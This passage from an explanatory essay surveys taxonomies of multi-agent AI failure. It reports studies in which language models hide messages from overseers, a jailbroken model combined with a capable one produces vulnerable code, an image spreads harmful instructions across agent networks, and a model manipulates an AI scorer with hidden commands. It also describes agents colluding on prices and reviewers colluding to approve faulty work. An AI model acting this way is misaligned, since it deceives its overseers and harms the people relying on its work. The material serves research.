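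The evidence that collusion gets worse is stronger. In tests of covert messaging that Hammond and colleagues report, GPT-2 couldn't pass a hidden message at all, GPT-3.5 did so without detection 18 per cent of the time, and GPT-4 26 per cent. Agents can also get better at colluding without a better model. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026), one language model repeatedly revised the strategic guidance that two sellers shared. The sellers found more stable ways to collude without an explicit agreement, and these also worked in markets not used in the revisions.

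On the other hand, if a weaker model overshoots the monopoly price, as the GPT-5-mini agents did, a better one may charge less. The closest to a direct test is Fish and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 still set high prices, but GPT-4's profits were already close to the monopoly level, so collusion had little room to get worse.

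## Failures that do not depend on agents' objectives

The forecast that better agents will miscoordinate less but collude more applies to agents that competently pursue their objectives. Hammond and colleagues note that groups of agents can also fail because of general incompetence or vulnerability to attack, whatever their objectives. They assign eight of their 13 case studies to miscoordination, conflict or collusion, and list the other five only under risk factors, which are conditions that can lead to failure.

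In a 2024 experiment by Jones and colleagues, an attacker wanted vulnerable code that a capable model would refuse to write and that a weaker model with fewer safeguards couldn't write. The attacker split the work, sending the difficult but harmless-looking parts to the capable model and the easy but harmful parts to the weaker one. Claude 3 Opus and a jailbroken Llama 2 70B, both now old models, each succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time alone, but 43 per cent of the time when combined. Only the attacker had a harmful aim, so comparing the two models' objectives would not have revealed the danger.

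### Seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues describe seven risk factors, which they consider largely independent of what the agents want:

| Risk factor | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things relevant to a joint decision that others don't | A seller knows a used car's condition and the buyer doesn't |
| Network effects | A small change in one agent or connection can alter the behaviour of the whole group | Many agents run on one model, and an update changes them all at once |
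| Selection pressures | Training, and people's choices about which agents to keep, favour some behaviours over others | Developers keep the agents that beat their rivals, and these turn out to be aggressive |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to each other produce feedback loops, cycles or sudden shifts | Each agent's sale prompts the next agent to sell |
| Commitment and trust | Agents miss joint gains because they can't make credible promises, or do harm because they can make credible threats | Victims are more willing to pay a ransom if the hacker can credibly promise to restore their files |
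| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that none of its members has | Separate tools for planning research, predicting molecules' properties and making chemicals could together design a dangerous compound |
| Multi-agent security | Interaction between many agents gives attackers new methods and targets | An attacker splits a harmful task between two models |

The factors overlap. For example, private information might start a conflict, and a feedback loop might then escalate it. The list also mixes causes with results, since private information exists before anything goes wrong, whereas emergent agency develops within a group. Hammond and colleagues don't claim that the list is complete. They call their discussion of emergent agency speculative, and emergent agency is the only factor without its own case study.

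Private information can contribute to miscoordination, conflict and collusion. For example, suppose an agent that manages a firm's trucks knows which ones have faulty gearboxes but has no time to tell the agent that plans the routes. The two agents may then miscoordinate by sending a faulty truck on the longest trip.

A buyer can't rely on an agent's claim that the truck it is selling is in good condition. Suppose a good truck is worth 8,000 euros to the seller and 10,000 to the buyer, a faulty one is worth 2,000 to the buyer, and half the trucks on the market are faulty. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most 6,000, the average value of a truck to the buyer. The good truck therefore stays unsold, and the result is a conflict failure in which the two sides miss a joint gain of 2,000.

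Finally, if the agent and an inspection agent both know about a fault that the owner doesn't, they can collude to declare the truck safe. Hammond and colleagues report that language models were better at hiding messages from an overseer when they shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. High-frequency trading programs drove trading volume to almost eight times its level at the same time the day before. According to Hammond and colleagues, later studies concluded that the programs contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary market imbalances, but didn't cause it.

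Programs that react quickly to a fall in price can amplify it. In a simple model, each fall prompts programs to sell, and their sales lower the price again by *k* times the previous fall. An initial fall of 1 point then grows to 1/(1 − *k*) points in total, which is 2 points if *k* is 0.5 and 10 if *k* is 0.9. If *k* is 1 or more, the price keeps falling until something outside this feedback loop stops it. A few more programs that follow similar rules could raise *k* from 0.9 to 1, and the next shock would then keep lowering the price in a market that had absorbed every earlier one.

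The crash is hard to place in the grid. The bottom row covers agents that are supposed to compete, as regulators want traders to do, but the only failure in that row is unwanted cooperation, which a chain of sales doesn't require. In the top row, the crash counts as conflict only if it was off the Pareto frontier. A trader who bought near the lowest price may have gained from it, so the classification could depend on whether someone compensated that buyer.

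Knowing the traders' objectives doesn't help much in choosing a remedy either. A temporary halt in trading, like the one during the 2010 crash, gives slower buyers time to respond. It works whether the traders are rivals or branches of one bank.

In 2011, a feedback loop between two simple pricing programs on Amazon drove the price of a biology textbook to 24 million dollars. If one program always sets its price 1 per cent below its rival's, and the rival always sets its price 25 per cent above the first's, each round multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.25 = 1.2375. A 50-dollar book then passes 24 million dollars after 62 rounds. The sellers could hardly have gained, because nobody would pay that much, but a regulator who looked only at prices might suspect collusion.

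### An error that obedient agents pass on

Hammond and colleagues also tested how well agents preserve facts when one agent's output becomes the next one's input. GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles, each time in a different style, such as for teenagers or with humour. After each rewrite, it answered ten factual questions about the original article. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 per cent at the start to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite.

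On average, each rewrite lost about 6 per cent of the answers that had still been correct, a loss that an editor comparing consecutive versions might not notice. At the same rate, 20 rewrites would leave about 30 per cent of the initially correct answers. Some of the loss may be harmless, since a humorous version of an article can reasonably leave out details. But a reader of the final version can't tell which facts are missing or wrong.

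This is miscoordination if all the rewriting agents share the owner's goal of an accurate article, but that goal does little to explain the result. Copies of photocopies get worse in the same way, and a photocopier has no goals. The length of the chain, the loss at each step, and whether anyone compares the final version with the original explain more. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that checking each component can't replace checking the whole system, and this chain is a good example because each step looks almost faultless.

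An attacker can also deliberately exploit the connections between agents. Gu and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single altered image could spread harmful instructions through a simulated network of up to a million agents. The number of steps this took grew only logarithmically with the size of the network. For example, if the number of infected agents doubles at each step, 20 steps are enough to reach a million.

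### When the objective changes with the prompt

To classify a failure by the agents' objectives, we need to know what those objectives are. A language model's objectives may depend on the wording of its prompt.

Suppose a prompt makes each agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma value the other's payoff a fraction *w* as much as its own. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 + 3*w*, and defecting against one is worth 5. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5*w* and defecting is worth 1 + *w*.

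Both agents defect whatever the other does if *w* is below 1/4, and both cooperate if it is above 2/3. Between those values, each agent does best by doing the opposite of the other, so they face a new problem of who should give way. If *w* is exactly 1, the agents have identical objectives and the game belongs in another column of the grid. The payoff table in the prompt is the same in every case, so a designer who doesn't know *w* can't tell which game the agents are playing.

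Several experiments suggest that wording affects how agents behave. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Campedelli and colleagues in which giving language models roles, without telling them how to act, could lead to coercion or manipulation. Some of Zeng and Rudzicz's agents accepted or refused a secret tool depending on how the offer was worded, and GovSim's agents did better in a scenario about fish than in one about sheep.

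An agent's behaviour can change while its objective stays the same. In another case study by Hammond and colleagues, Llama 2 7B Chat had to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score. The researchers had first trained it on 120 invented documents that mentioned how to manipulate language models with hidden commands. The model tried to manipulate the scorer in 4 per cent of cases when told that the scorer was another language model, but never when told that people would do the scoring. Its goal was the same in both conditions, but hidden commands could work only on a language model.

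A neutral description of the secret tool may likewise have changed what Zeng and Rudzicz's agents thought the rules allowed, rather than their objectives. An experimenter could test this by asking agents to describe the rules and predict the other player's move before they choose. If their answers stay the same but their choices change, a shift in objectives becomes more likely, though their answers may not reflect what drives their choices.

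Some dispositions also survive rewording. Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini kept theirs when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues retold their game as a story. Objectives are therefore sometimes stable enough to use, but a label based on one prompt may not apply to another.

Designers can't fix the problem just by writing the objective down. In *Institutional AI*, a written ban on collusion failed, and the paper describes such a policy as an instruction rather than a binding incentive. It also cites research showing that training may not uniquely determine the goals a system learns, so the system can competently pursue the wrong goal in a new situation.

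Objectives may also change while agents interact. In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) suggest that small differences between agents can gradually lead a group to pursue something new, such as agreement for its own sake. They propose measuring this "goal drift" by comparing the group's initial objectives with its behaviour after a long interaction, but they haven't tested the measure.

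We could instead classify failures by what the principals want. The labels would then be more stable, because a firm's interest in its harvest doesn't change when an engineer rewords its agent's prompt. They would also show who loses from a failure. But they would be less useful for predicting behaviour, because the agents choose the actions.

### Sorting by over-optimisation or by scale

Other researchers have classified multi-agent failures without starting from how agents' objectives relate. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the gap between an agent's goal and the metric it uses to pursue that goal. The metric may track the goal well in ordinary conditions and badly in extreme ones, and other agents can create those extreme conditions. Manheim distinguishes five kinds of failure:

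- Accidental steering occurs when several agents together push a system into a state that at least one of them didn't anticipate.
- Coordination failure occurs when agents clash despite having potentially compatible goals.
- Adversarial optimisation occurs when one agent exploits gaps in another's model of the situation.
- Input spoofing and filtering means feeding an agent false evidence or hiding true evidence from it.
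- Goal co-option means taking control of a system that an agent runs on or relies on, for example to change its reward.

In one of Manheim's models of accidental steering, each agent controls one variable and can't see the others. Leaving out a constant, the value of the shared goal equals the sum of all the variables if that sum is at or below a threshold, and the negative of the sum if it is above. Suppose the threshold is 100 and five agents have each reached 20, so the goal is worth 100. If one agent moves to 21, its own metric improves by 1, but the goal's value drops to −101.

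In the grid, this is miscoordination because the agents share a goal. Manheim also applies the model to overfishing, where fleets in different regions each see only their local stock. Those fleets are usually selfish, so the collapse would count as conflict in the grid. Manheim's classification shows that nobody sees the total in either case. The difference in goals, which the grid captures, explains why publishing the total may be enough for the five agents but not for the fleets.

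Manheim's classification also covers attacks, which the grid does not. But it leaves out successful collusion, because he defines failure as behaviour that harms the agent's own outcome. The two kettle shops profit from high prices, so they don't fail by this definition.

Bisconti and colleagues sort risks by scale. The micro level covers two to five agents and includes words gradually changing meaning and harmful instructions passing from one agent to another. The meso level covers dozens to hundreds of agents and includes false consensus and errors that compound as agents reuse each other's output. At the macro level, the behaviour of the whole system departs from its designers' objectives.

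This gives the rewriting experiment a natural label, cascading reliability loss, and suggests measures such as contagion velocity, the time an error takes to reach half the agents. However, Bisconti and colleagues put miscoordination, conflict and collusion all at the macro level, although these can occur between just two agents, as when two robots block each other or two shops fix prices. Like Pierucci and colleagues, they use "miscoordination" for what appears as conflict in the grid. They describe their taxonomy as conceptual and preliminary.

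### Sorting by what went wrong in the record

MAST, the taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues, starts from records of actual runs, so it describes what agents did and requires no guess about what they wanted. *LumiMAS* (2025) and *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) give short definitions of several of its 14 failure modes. Placed in the grid, some belong in one cell, some could belong in several, and some don't belong anywhere:

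| MAST failure mode | What happens | Place in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Disobey task specification | An agent ignores the task's requirements | None, since an agent can do this alone |
| Reasoning–action mismatch | An agent's behaviour doesn't match its reasoning | None, for the same reason |
| Fail to ask for clarification | An agent goes ahead despite an ambiguity | Miscoordination, if a teammate could have resolved it |
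| Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards what another contributed | Miscoordination in a team, but possibly a tactic in a negotiation |
| Information withholding | An agent fails to share important information | Miscoordination if a teammate forgets, conflict if a negotiator's secrecy prevents a deal, collusion if agents hide a fault from their owner |
| Incorrect verification | An agent approves a wrong result | Miscoordination if the reviewer makes a mistake, collusion if it wants faulty work approved |

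Most of the modes fit teams with a common task, because those are the systems Cemri and colleagues studied. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the agents in those systems shared a workspace and a program that directed them. It instead examines agents that keep private records and work for different principals. Some MAST modes, such as a conversation reset, don't arise there. Others change meaning when a researcher judges them by a principal's interests, and some new failures appear, such as when one agent has a useful ability that the others never discover.

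MAST also links each mode to the stage of work where it typically emerges (*Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown*, 2026), which helps an engineer decide where to intervene. Researchers can also count how often each mode occurs. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, incorrect verification occurred in 66 per cent of failed runs with Gemini 3 Flash and 14 per cent of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94 and 50 per cent, so wrong approvals were common even in successful runs.

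The counts are easy to misread as evidence about causes. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* attributes 79 per cent of the failures in MAST's data to specification and coordination rather than to limits of the underlying models. That figure may come from an early version of the data. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that specification issues made up 41.77 per cent of failures in a set of just over 200 records and misalignment between agents made up 36.94 per cent, a total of about 79 per cent. *Maat* (2026) warns that the percentages differ between revisions.

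Each category describes what went wrong, not why it happened. An agent that ignores a clear instruction counts towards the specification category, though a better model might have followed it. The share of failures in that category, whatever its exact size, therefore doesn't show that better models wouldn't help. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues claim only that better models "will be insufficient to address the full taxonomy". This is compatible with Hammond and colleagues' expectation that miscoordination will become less common without disappearing.

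An engineer can use both classifications on the same failure. Suppose a team of agents delivers faulty code that its reviewer approved. Under MAST, the failure is incorrect verification, so the engineer examines the review. The engineer then has to determine the reviewer's objective. If the objective was correct code and the reviewer missed the fault, better tests may be enough. If the objective was only to get the code approved, the reviewer could ignore or weaken those tests, and the engineer needs a reviewer that doesn't share the coder's goal.
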